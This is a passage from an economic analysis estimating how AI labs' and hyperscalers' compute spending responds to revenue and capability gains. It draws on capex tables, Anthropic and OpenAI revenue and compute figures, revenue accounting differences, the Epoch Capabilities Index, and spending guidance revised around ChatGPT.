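The division matters because the two parts probably respond differently to revenue. A lab with more paying customers needs more chips to serve them, but it can choose how much of the extra money to spend on research. Suppose ε is 1 for serving and 0.3 for research. The response of total compute spending is then the average of the two, weighted by their shares, which is 0.65 for a lab that divides its compute evenly and about 0.33 for one with Z.ai's division. The total response rises as serving takes a larger share, even if neither part becomes more responsive. A forecaster who wants to predict improvements in models needs data on the research part alone, which labs have rarely published. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding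 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things that labs should report regularly.

Spending and computing power can also grow at different rates. OpenAI's data-centre capacity, measured in gigawatts, grew a little under tenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips to about 1.7 million (90 percent interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). Anthropic's spending rose faster in the third quarter than the amount of compute it bought, because about half of its bill went on costly short-term compute.

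This measure doesn't work for Google DeepMind or Meta's AI lab, because they use their parent companies' chips and don't rent from an outside provider. Epoch AI has to guess how many of each parent's chips go to the lab, and its interval for DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

### What hyperscalers build

The longest consistent record of AI spending comes from the companies that own the data centres. Wachter and Wachter compiled these figures for capital expenditure, in billions of dollars:

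| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total | Change on previous year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 | |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 | −3% |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 | +51% |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 | +69% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 | +98% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 | +44% |

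Only the rows up to 2025 record actual spending. For 2026, four of the firms gave guidance in filings, and Wachter and Wachter took the midpoint where a firm gave a range. Microsoft doesn't put an annual figure in its filings, so its number comes from analysts' compilations. No firm had issued formal guidance for 2027 when the paper appeared in June 2026, so Wachter and Wachter built the 2027 row from signed contracts, leases and recent trends.

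The 2027 row is unsuitable for estimating ε because its Oracle figure assumes ε = 1. Wachter and Wachter derived that figure from Oracle's own revenue forecast by assuming that the company would keep spending about 75 cents on capital for each dollar of revenue. A regression that included the figure would partly recover that assumption.

The totals also include much spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Amazon's guidance of $200 billion for 2026 covers robotics and satellites as well as AI. The companies don't report AI spending separately, but their total spending was flat at about $150 billion in 2022 and 2023, which is a rough estimate of their non-AI spending. If all of that was unrelated to AI and has stayed constant since, AI spending was $76 billion in 2024 and $231 billion in 2025, and will be about $605 billion in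 2026. That is threefold growth in 2025 and 2.6-fold growth in 2026, a slowdown, whereas growth in the full totals speeds up. Between 2024 and 2026, the logarithm of the adjusted series rises 1.7 times as much as that of the full series, so an ε calculated from it would be 1.7 times as large. The true value is probably between the two estimates, because some of the $150 billion was already going into AI.

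Differences in financial years distort the growth rates further. Microsoft's year ends in June and Oracle's in May. The table uses financial years up to 2025 but calendar years, or close to it, for 2026 and 2027, so these two firms' growth from 2025 to 2026 covers about 18 months. The quarterly figures in Wachter and Wachter's appendix imply, roughly, that Microsoft spent a little over $80 billion in calendar 2025 rather than the table's $65 billion, and that Oracle spent about $34 billion rather than $21 billion. That would make the five-firm total for 2025 about $412 billion and growth in 2026 about 83 percent instead of 98 percent.

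Leases cause smaller errors, which arise because companies can either build data centres or lease them long term, and they count leases differently. Microsoft's figure includes cash paid for finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. Meta's includes repayments on such leases from 2023 on, but not in 2022. Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle report only their cash purchases. Oracle's figure also leaves out chips that its customers buy or pay for in advance. Wachter and Wachter estimate that, at the peak of construction, the equipment in Oracle's data centres could be worth 1.3 to 2 times what its capital expenditure suggests.

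Smaller owners are missing too. Elon Musk's xAI and four specialist companies that rent out AI chips (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda) spent about $17 billion in 2024. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' 2025 spending at $38 billion in their main text and $41 billion in an appendix, and expect about $95 billion in 2026. Some of these numbers rest on press reports, because Crusoe and Lambda publish no audited accounts. Including the five companies would raise the 2026 total by about an eighth. Their spending is growing faster than the hyperscalers', but it is small enough that including it would raise total growth in 2026 only from 98 percent to a little over 100 percent.

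Data on AI chips can be used to check the spending figures. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Their spending therefore covers most of the world's total but has probably grown a little faster than it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is faster than the five firms' spending has grown, as expected when a dollar buys more computation every year. But higher prices can also raise spending. Meta attributed part of a $10 billion increase in its 2026 spending guidance to more expensive components.

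### Signed commitments and double counting

Commitments show a change of plan earliest, because companies sign contracts before they build. They are also the hardest to add up. In October and November 2026, totals for Anthropic alone ranged from $567 billion to more than $1 trillion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported a compute bill of up to $750 billion in a draft of the company's filing, with up to $150 billion of that still under negotiation. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave the $567 billion figure when the filing became public a few days later. The amended version lists $895.4 billion but leaves out another $150 to $175 billion of expected compute payments, which would bring the total above $1 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

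Payment dates matter as much as the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November, with about half, $451.6 billion, due before the end of 2030. That averages a little over $100 billion a year, more than two and a half times the current rate of compute spending. But if Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year, it would use up the $451.6 billion by about the autumn of 2028. Commitments are thus closer to a minimum for future spending than to a forecast of it. They also grow in jumps, since Google Cloud alone accounts for $111 billion of the draft's total, so their growth in any one quarter is weak evidence about ε.

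Adding the measures together counts some machines twice. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a hyperscaler builds one and rents it to a lab for five years at a price that just covers these costs. The hyperscaler reports $38 billion of capital expenditure at the start, and the lab reports about $8.5 billion of compute spending a year, for a total of $42.5 billion. Adding the two gives about $80 billion for a data centre that cost $42.5 billion to build and run.

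The same contract can be counted more than once. Anthropic's promise to pay Google Cloud is a commitment for Anthropic and part of Google's order backlog. Wachter and Wachter also cite Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with Amazon as reasons for their estimate of Amazon's 2027 capital expenditure. When Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave, it records the payment as an operating cost, so CoreWeave's capital expenditure can be added to Microsoft's without double counting. But Wachter and Wachter leave Applied Digital and Hut 8 out of their main figures because the two companies' tenants may count their leases as capital expenditure.

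The double count also combines spending from different times. A hyperscaler's spending rises while it builds data centers, and the lab's spending rises a year or more later, when the chips are running. If AI revenue jumped today, commitments might respond within weeks, capital expenditure within a year or two, and multi-year rental payments last.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Estimating β also requires a measure of capability, but most individual tests are useful only briefly because models soon approach the maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks the scores of OpenAI's models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 86.4 percent and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent by answering correctly.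 MMLU scores therefore show little improvement between 2023 and 2025.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this by combining many benchmarks. As the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, it uses item response theory, a method that can place test-takers on one scale even when they have sat different exams. In its basic form, the method predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

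score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A statistical fit finds the values that best match all the known scores at once. Scores on old, easy benchmarks help estimate the capability of early models, and scores on new, hard ones help estimate that of the latest models. Results from models tested on both kinds put all the estimates on the same scale.

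Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. Epoch AI also found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. Its paper *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined.

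Dividing the yearly growth in log spending by 14 shows how much depends on the choice of spending measure:

| Spending measure | Growth per year | Log growth per index point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 0.10 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | 0.08 |
| Five-firm capital expenditure, 2024–2026 | 1.8-fold | 0.04 |
| The same, less $150 billion a year | 2.8-fold | 0.07 |

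Each of these numbers is calculated as if capability caused all the growth in spending, including growth that came from cheap credit, rivalry or anything else that changed in those years, so none of them is an estimate of β. Even before any attempt to separate those causes, the highest is more than twice the lowest.

Measurement errors in the index lower estimates of β. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval's width of nearly seven points equals about half a year of progress at the recent trend. Such errors matter little over several years, but a quarter's progress is only about 3.5 points. If true quarterly gains vary around their average by 2 points, and measurement errors add independent variation of the same size, a regression of spending growth on measured gains would give about half the true β. Epoch AI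 has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. All the scores used to estimate β should come from one version of the index, so that a change of method isn't mistaken for progress.

The index also covers only models that people outside the lab can test. A lab's managers see a new model's results months before its release and may order more chips because of them. Spending would then rise before the index does, even though the capability gain caused the spending.

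### Why the scale matters

The units of the index are arbitrary. Doubling C and D and halving a halves β without changing the predicted scores, which is harmless as long as everyone uses the same index. Indexes can also differ on which models improved, and changing the units cannot fix that.

Kaplan's post compares pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's own version of the capability index. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Suppose a customer or investor raised spending by half over that period. Measured on the index, β would be about 0.04 per point, but measured by loss, there would be almost no progress to explain the increase. The two scales can also rank models in opposite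 orders. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on the index against 149 for o3.

Two indexes with the same name can also differ. Anthropic built its version from Epoch AI's but uses mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a companion page to the online notes, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable because few tests link Anthropic's data to the public data.

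Item response theory corrects for the bunching of scores near the top of a test. With the discrimination parameter *a* set to 1, going from 50 to 73 percent correct counts as about one unit of capability, and so does going from 95 to 98 percent. But the unit is still based on the odds of answering test questions correctly, so even a perfect score would not measure what customers will pay for.

Suppose a job has ten steps, a mistake at any step ruins the result, and an AI's odds of getting a single step right triple with each advance, so that every advance is the same distance on the scale. Its reliability on one step goes from 50 percent to 75, 90, 96 and 99, while its chance of finishing the whole job correctly goes from 0.1 percent to 6, 35, 70 and 88. A business would pay almost nothing for the first advance, a great deal for the second and third, and less for the fourth. If spending follows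 what businesses will pay, β would be small at first, then large, then smaller again. The market contains many jobs of different lengths, which smooths out these jumps, but β still need not be constant.

An estimator could let β change with the level of the index, but there would then be more numbers to estimate from the same few years. Revenue avoids this problem because it already measures what customers pay. Its only gap is that it doesn't capture how investors react to progress that nobody has paid for yet.

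## Lab revenue set against compute spending

Estimating ε requires comparing revenue with spending, but the revenue record for AI labs is short and patchy. According to You and Bye, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and about $105 billion by August. The run rate therefore grew at yearly rates of 3.1-fold, then 4.7-fold, then 7.5-fold.

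The two firms contributed very unequally. In billions of dollars a year:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2024 | about 2 | about 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Start of 2025 | 5–6 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Start of 2026 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| August 2026 | 40 | 65 | 105 |
| End of October 2026 | about 50 | 81 | about 131 |

The last row adds Anthropic's own figure for October 31, which EconoTimes reported, to OpenAI's run rate. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts that run rate at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. The combined figure grew from $105 billion to $131 billion in three months, or about 2.4-fold a year, which is much slower than in the spring. You and Bye had already noticed a slowdown, with the combined figure nearly doubling in the first quarter of 2026 and then taking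 about four months to double again.

The series leaves out Google, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business. Epoch AI tried to infer that revenue for 2023 and 2024 from web traffic and app use, and allowed for an error of up to a factor of five in either direction. Including such a rough estimate would add more noise than information. The two labs in the series make up most of the market for frontier models. For the whole generative AI industry, You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View of about $175 billion a year in June 2026.

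### Run rates, leaks and cloud sales

When a company is growing, its run rate at the end of a year exceeds its revenue for that year. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for the year was only about $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' reading of its prospectus, cited by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. A company growing ninefold at a steady pace would collect about 40 percent of its final run rate over the year. Anthropic collected about half, because much of its growth came early in 2025. The two measures also grew by different amounts, with the run rate rising ninefold during 2025 and full-year revenue reaching twelve times that of 2024.

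Companies also calculate run rates differently. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* (Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati) defines annualised revenue as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. According to Landymore, OpenAI now combines its income from active subscriptions with an estimate of the coming year's usage, extrapolated from recent data, so part of its run rate is a forecast.

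Most of the early figures come from leaks or remarks by executives. When Epoch AI fitted trends to the reports for 2023 and 2024, it assumed that each could be wrong by about 30 percent in amount and two weeks in date. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and at that speed a two-week error in the date changes the figure by about a fifth.

Sources disagree about OpenAI's revenue run rate. Press reports put it at $1.6 billion in late 2023, but Friar, the company's finance chief, later gave $2 billion for that year. She gave $6 billion for the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) gives $5 billion for the start of 2025. Each series shows roughly threefold growth in 2024, so the disagreement matters only when someone mixes them. Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026) gives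 $21.4 billion for the end of 2025, which implies 4.3-fold growth from the hub's $5 billion but 3.6-fold growth from Friar's $6 billion.

Much better data on Anthropic became available when the company filed to go public in October 2026. The filing also showed that the best leaks about revenue had been accurate. In August, Fortune (2026) published preliminary second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion, from documents seen by Bloomberg, and Rijo gives the filed figure as $11.555 billion. Leaks about costs were less accurate. The leaked projections for 2025 had Anthropic's revenue almost exactly right, but put its loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation at $5.2 billion. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion. The two losses are measured differently, so the gap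 overstates the error, but an outsider who estimated Anthropic's spending from the leaked loss would have put it too low.

OpenAI has published no such accounts, but the writer Ed Zitron made its audited statement for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the statement's main figures as $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs.

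The largest accounting difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is in how they record sales through cloud companies. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use Anthropic's model, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

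A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10 percent. On a run rate of $65 billion, that is $4 billion to $6.5 billion, so You and Bye's combined $105 billion would become roughly $100 billion. An error of this size hardly matters for ε. It would have no effect if the percentage stayed the same from year to year, but a change of method partway through a series could distort the estimate.

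### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

On September 29, 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown more than 70 percent since the start of the quarter and was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The earlier figure was higher because OpenAI had "grossed up" its revenue to include the full value of partner sales, to give investors a figure comparable with Anthropic's. According to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a source also told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a September figure of almost $50 billion.

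Grossing up OpenAI's revenue to include all partner sales added 40 percent, while the opposite adjustment would reduce Anthropic's by only 6 to 10 percent. This is probably because OpenAI keeps a small part of what its partners charge, while Anthropic keeps most of it. For example, if OpenAI received a fifth of partner sales, $25 billion of those sales would add $5 billion to revenue in its own accounts and $25 billion to its grossed-up revenue, which would explain the $20 billion difference.

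An analyst who took the $70 billion figure at face value would have estimated a much lower ε. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, or 2.3-fold over nine months. Its revenue run rate grew from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in September 2026. Dividing the logarithm of the nine-month growth factor for spending by the logarithm of the one for revenue gives an ε of 0.97, or 0.70 if the final run rate is $70 billion. The error is larger over a shorter period. OpenAI's reported run rate in the summer was about $40 billion, and if that was two months before the September figure, ε is 0.82 with $50 billion and 0.33 with $70 billion.

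The reported growth of more than 70 percent may still have been right if OpenAI also grossed up the starting figure. Its ordinary run rate would then have risen from about $29 billion to $50 billion over the quarter, which fits the quarterly revenue well. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, equivalent to $27 billion a year. The third quarter's $10 billion is equivalent to $40 billion a year, about midway between $29 billion and $50 billion.

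Grossing up revenue would also require a matching change to spending, because part of the cloud provider's share pays for the chips that run the model. If the customer's whole $100 counts as AI revenue, the cost of the chips that served that customer should count as AI spending, whether the lab or the cloud provider bought them.

### Three ratios of growth

The simplest way to attach a number to the spending response is to divide the log growth of spending by the log growth of revenue, as in the OpenAI example. If nothing but revenue had moved spending, and spending had no effect on revenue, the result would be ε. The available data for 2025 allow three such ratios:

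| Spending | Revenue | Ratio using run rates | Ratio using yearly revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure, $226 billion to $381 billion | Both labs together | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Anthropic's compute spending, fourfold | Anthropic | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| OpenAI's compute spending, threefold | OpenAI | 0.86 | 0.83 |

With run rates, the calculation for the hyperscalers is ln(381/226) / ln(30/6.5), or 0.52 divided by 1.53. Anthropic's is ln 4 / ln 9. OpenAI's ratio is often rounded to one, since both its spending and its revenue roughly tripled. LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025* reports, citing Friar's post, that computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 while annualised revenue grew from $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Using gigawatts instead of dollars for compute and exactly $20 billion for revenue gives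 a ratio of 0.96. The table uses the more precise revenue figure of $21.4 billion and a compute bill that tripled to more than $15 billion.

The run-rate column covers a different period from the compute spending and capital expenditure figures, which are yearly totals. A run rate describes a single moment, so its growth from January 2025 to January 2026 mostly reflects what happened during 2025, while growth in yearly totals compares the whole of 2024 with the whole of 2025. The last column therefore uses full-year revenue. Anthropic's figures come from its filing. OpenAI's 2024 figure of about $3.5 billion is an estimate based on its reported run rates for that year.

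The corrected windows still don't match perfectly because Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years end well before December, so some of the "2025" spending happened in 2024. Subtracting a rough $150 billion a year for the hyperscalers' non-AI spending has a much larger effect, raising their ratio from 0.34 to 0.73. The definition of AI spending therefore matters far more here than anything about revenue.

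The ratio for the hyperscalers is low partly because it compares an industry with its two fastest-growing customers. Epoch AI finds that revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world total. While the labs can do this by taking a larger share of existing capacity, the hyperscalers' spending doesn't need to grow as fast as the labs' revenue. Once the labs use most of the world's AI compute, that spending will have to keep pace, and the ratio should rise even if nobody's attitude to investment has changed.

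The 2026 figures lead to similar estimates for the hyperscalers and for Anthropic. If the two labs' revenue in the last quarter matches their autumn run rates, the labs will take in about $88 billion this year, five times as much as in 2025. The hyperscalers expect their capital expenditure to double to $755 billion, which gives a ratio of about 0.43, or 0.38 after correcting for the financial years.

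Sacra reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026. Revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion over the same periods. The 2025 revenue figure is an estimate because the first quarter has to be inferred from run rates. The ratio of log growth in compute expense to log growth in revenue is again 0.56.

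This stability disappears over shorter periods. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 2.4-fold and its compute expense 1.6-fold, a ratio of 0.55. Between the second and third quarters, revenue grew by 47 percent and compute expense by 78 percent, a ratio of 1.5. The figures all come from one company's filing, so leaks and mismatched definitions can't explain the difference. The price of compute explains some of it, since Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter. If that capacity cost twice the usual price and Anthropic bought no such capacity in the second quarter, the second ratio would have been about 0.7 at usual prices. Anyone estimating ε from quarterly data would have to decide whether paying more per chip counts as a stronger response.

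None of the three ratios is a causal estimate of ε, because compute also brings in revenue and new models can raise both at once. Inverting a ratio gives a figure for φ, the effect of spending on revenue, from the same two growth rates. For Anthropic that would be 1/0.56, or about 1.8. But the product of the two figures is exactly one whatever the data, and one is the value at which the loop no longer settles. The two readings could therefore both be right only by coincidence, and the growth rates alone give no reason to prefer either.

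Errors in the revenue figures add to this uncertainty. If the OpenAI run rates at both ends of 2025 carry the 30 percent error that Epoch AI assumed for earlier reports, the ratio of 0.86 could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 1.3. A longer series would reduce this uncertainty, since the same error at each end matters less when revenue has grown a hundredfold, but it wouldn't help establish whether revenue drove compute spending or the reverse.

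### Compute spending per dollar of revenue

A ratio below one means that compute spending falls as a share of revenue, and at Anthropic it has fallen a long way. At OpenAI it has hardly moved:

| Period | Anthropic's compute spending per dollar of revenue | OpenAI's compute spending per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | about $4.50 | about $1.40 |
| 2025 | about $1.50 | about $1.15 |
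| 2026 | $0.57 (first nine months) | about $1.40 (expected) |

Anthropic's ratios for 2024 and 2025 are based on the assumption that its compute spending grew exactly fourfold each year from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's ratio for 2026 is its planned $50 billion of compute spending divided by revenue of about $35 billion. Errors of 20 or 30 percent in these ratios would not hide the difference between the two companies. One reason for the difference is that Anthropic started out tiny. A lab needs a large research cluster before it has anything to sell, so it has already taken on these costs when its first billions of revenue arrive. OpenAI had passed that stage by 2024.

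The leaked OpenAI accounts support the 2025 figure. Cape Fear Advisors reports that close to half of the company's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. OpenAI also owes Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. If that share came to about $2.6 billion in 2025 and is included in those costs, then roughly $14 billion of the payments to Microsoft went to compute and other services. OpenAI also bought some compute from other suppliers.

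Based on Sacra's figures, research appears to account for much of the increase in compute spending planned at OpenAI in 2026. Running models for customers cost $8.4 billion in 2025, and the company projected $14.1 billion for 2026, a rise of about 70 percent in a year when revenue is likely to grow 2.7-fold. If total compute spending reaches $50 billion, spending on everything other than serving customers would grow more than fivefold. The exact split is doubtful because the projection and the $50 billion may date from different months, and serving costs could overshoot. Still, the figures are at odds with the assumption that serving customers is the part of a lab's compute that follows revenue most closely. OpenAI has been using outside funding to expand its research ahead of its sales.

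Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion a year earlier. OpenAI, by contrast, projected in September that between 2026 and 2030 it would spend $278 billion more than it takes in. If investors stopped funding it, OpenAI would have to cut its compute spending at once, whatever happened to its revenue.

Anthropic faces no such pressure. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before its shares went on sale. With that much cash, it could have spent far more on compute than it did. Its 2026 spending is therefore weak evidence of how much its revenue allowed it to spend, and better evidence of how much compute it wanted and could get. According to Nolan, Anthropic expects its own dedicated infrastructure to replace the expensive short-term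 compute, which should lower spending per dollar of revenue again even if the company uses more chips.

### What the labs expected

Labs order compute based on revenue forecasts, so the accuracy of those forecasts matters. For 2026, OpenAI was budgeting for revenue growth of roughly 2.2-fold and Anthropic for fourfold or less, according to investor reporting collected by Epoch AI. Both were forecasting a slowdown. Epoch AI estimated from past trends that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, though it found some evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold since July 2025.

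OpenAI's revenue has roughly matched its budget but repeatedly fallen short of the company's own targets. Its run rate grew 2.3-fold by the end of November, and its revenue for the year is on course to be about 2.7 times that of 2025. The Decoder reports that OpenAI missed an internal revenue goal for the first quarter, and Landymore reports that its November run rate was 20 percent below what it had hoped for. That implies a November target of about $62 billion, or 2.9-fold growth in eleven months, so OpenAI must have been aiming well above the budget it had shown investors. It isn't known whether the budget or the targets guided its compute orders. The difference matters for ε because OpenAI's 2026 revenue was a small positive surprise relative to the budget but a disappointment relative to the targets.

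Anthropic's forecast for 2026 was far too low. Fourfold growth, the upper end of the forecast, would have given it about $18 billion of revenue, but it had earned $33 billion by the end of September. At its October run rate, it will finish the year at around $53 billion, almost three times that upper end. Epoch AI's central estimate was that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion. The Next Web says this happened in April, at $30 billion.

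Anthropic's forecasts for the coming quarter were much more accurate than its longer-range ones. Augment Pulse, an investor newsletter, reports that Anthropic projected $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit for the second quarter of 2026. The results were $11.6 billion and $974 million. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes projections of $70 billion in revenue by 2028, together with an estimated $80 billion of cloud infrastructure costs through 2029. Anthropic's run rate had already passed $70 billion between July and October 2026.

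A surprise this large is more useful than a trend because Anthropic had ordered most of the compute it used early in 2026 without knowing about the surprise. If the extra revenue had raised spending quickly, compute spending should have jumped above its earlier path, but it barely did. Spending in the first nine months was 4.3 times that of the year before, compared with an earlier pace of about fourfold. Revenue was therefore nearly three times the forecast while spending was perhaps 7 percent above trend, which implies an elasticity of less than 0.1. Anthropic's planned spending for 2026 is not public, so this estimate uses the earlier trend instead, and that trend rests partly on outsiders' estimates for 2025.

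Anthropic's commitments for later years responded far more. The projection was $80 billion in cloud costs through 2029, but the company has since signed commitments with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030. The later figure covers an extra year and more kinds of infrastructure, but neither difference comes close to explaining a more than fivefold increase.

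## Spending plans after ChatGPT, reasoning models and DeepSeek

The hyperscalers tell investors several times a year how much they expect to spend. This guidance already reflects the trend, interest rates and whatever else managers knew when they gave it. If a company changes its figure after a surprise, the change therefore roughly measures its response to the news, just as Anthropic's unexpected 2026 revenue revealed how that lab responded.

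Three events look like suitable surprises. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and o1, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek offered a model comparable to o1 at a small fraction of the price.

### Reading a response from revised guidance

Suppose a company tells investors it will spend $40 billion next year. A new AI product then sells so well that forecasters raise their estimates of next year's AI revenue by 20 percent, and the company raises its plan to $44 billion. Dividing the log change in the plan by the log change in expected revenue gives ε = ln(44/40) / ln(1.2), or about 0.5.

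A company's spending plan for next year can't have caused another company's success last month, so the return effect φ doesn't bias the estimate. This avoids much of the circularity in the growth ratios.

However, AI news seldom meets the method's conditions. The surprise must have a date, so that it's clear which guidance came before it. The company must already have given a figure for the same period and the same kind of spending. Nothing else that affects spending may change between the two statements. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) face this last problem in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* when they compare the use of AI models before and after a new release. They point out that the comparison fails if another event, such as the arrival of a large new customer, moves the market at the same time. Their comparisons cover 20 days on either side of a release, whereas hyperscalers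 report every three months, which leaves room for much more unrelated news.

Estimating ε or β also requires measuring the size of the surprise, in percent of expected revenue or points of capability, and news stories rarely include that figure. Companies' spending guidance usually extends only to the end of the current or coming year. If a company responds by starting data centres that will open in two years, much of the extra spending falls in years for which it had not published a plan.

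### ChatGPT and the flat year of 2023

Four of the five hyperscalers gave the following guidance around the release of ChatGPT:

| Company | Last guidance before | First figure or direction after | Later in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | November 9, 2022: $34–37 billion for 2023 | February 1: $30–33 billion | October 25: $27–29 billion |
| Alphabet | October 25, 2022: no figure for 2023 | February 2: about the same as in 2022 | April 25: modestly higher than in 2022 |
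| Microsoft | October 25, 2022: next quarter above $6.6 billion | January 24: next quarter above $6.8 billion | April 25: next quarter materially higher |
| Amazon | No figure for 2023 | April 27: below the $59 billion of 2022 | |

Only Meta had a numerical plan for the whole of 2023, and in its first guidance after ChatGPT it cut the midpoint by 11 percent, from $35.5 billion to $31.5 billion. Applied mechanically, the method would imply that good news about AI makes companies spend less on it.

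Meta (2023) attributed the cut to a new data-centre design that cost less to build and could handle both AI and other work, an explanation that had little to do with ChatGPT. A cheaper design lowers spending even if the company installs as many chips as before. Meta was also cutting costs across the company. Reuters' *Meta stuns Street with lower costs, big buyback, upbeat sales* reports a $4.2 billion charge for layoffs, office closures and the change of data-centre strategy. It adds that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg named efficiency and generative AI as the company's two big themes for the year.

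Meta had decided to spend heavily on AI before ChatGPT was released. In October 2022, Meta (2022) forecast capital spending of $34 billion to $39 billion for the following year and attributed substantially all of the growth to AI capacity. It lowered the top of the range to $37 billion on November 9, three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Part of the AI spending that followed ChatGPT was therefore already planned, and a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly count it as a response to ChatGPT.

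Amazon's cut came from its warehouses, where it needed less new space in 2023 after greatly expanding its delivery network during the pandemic. MBI Deep Dives' *Amazon 1Q'23 Earnings Update* (2023) quotes the company as expecting lower investment mainly because of the fulfilment network, while it continued to invest in cloud infrastructure, including for large language models. CFO Dive (2023) quotes Amazon's finance chief as saying the company was "adding more dollars" to those areas.

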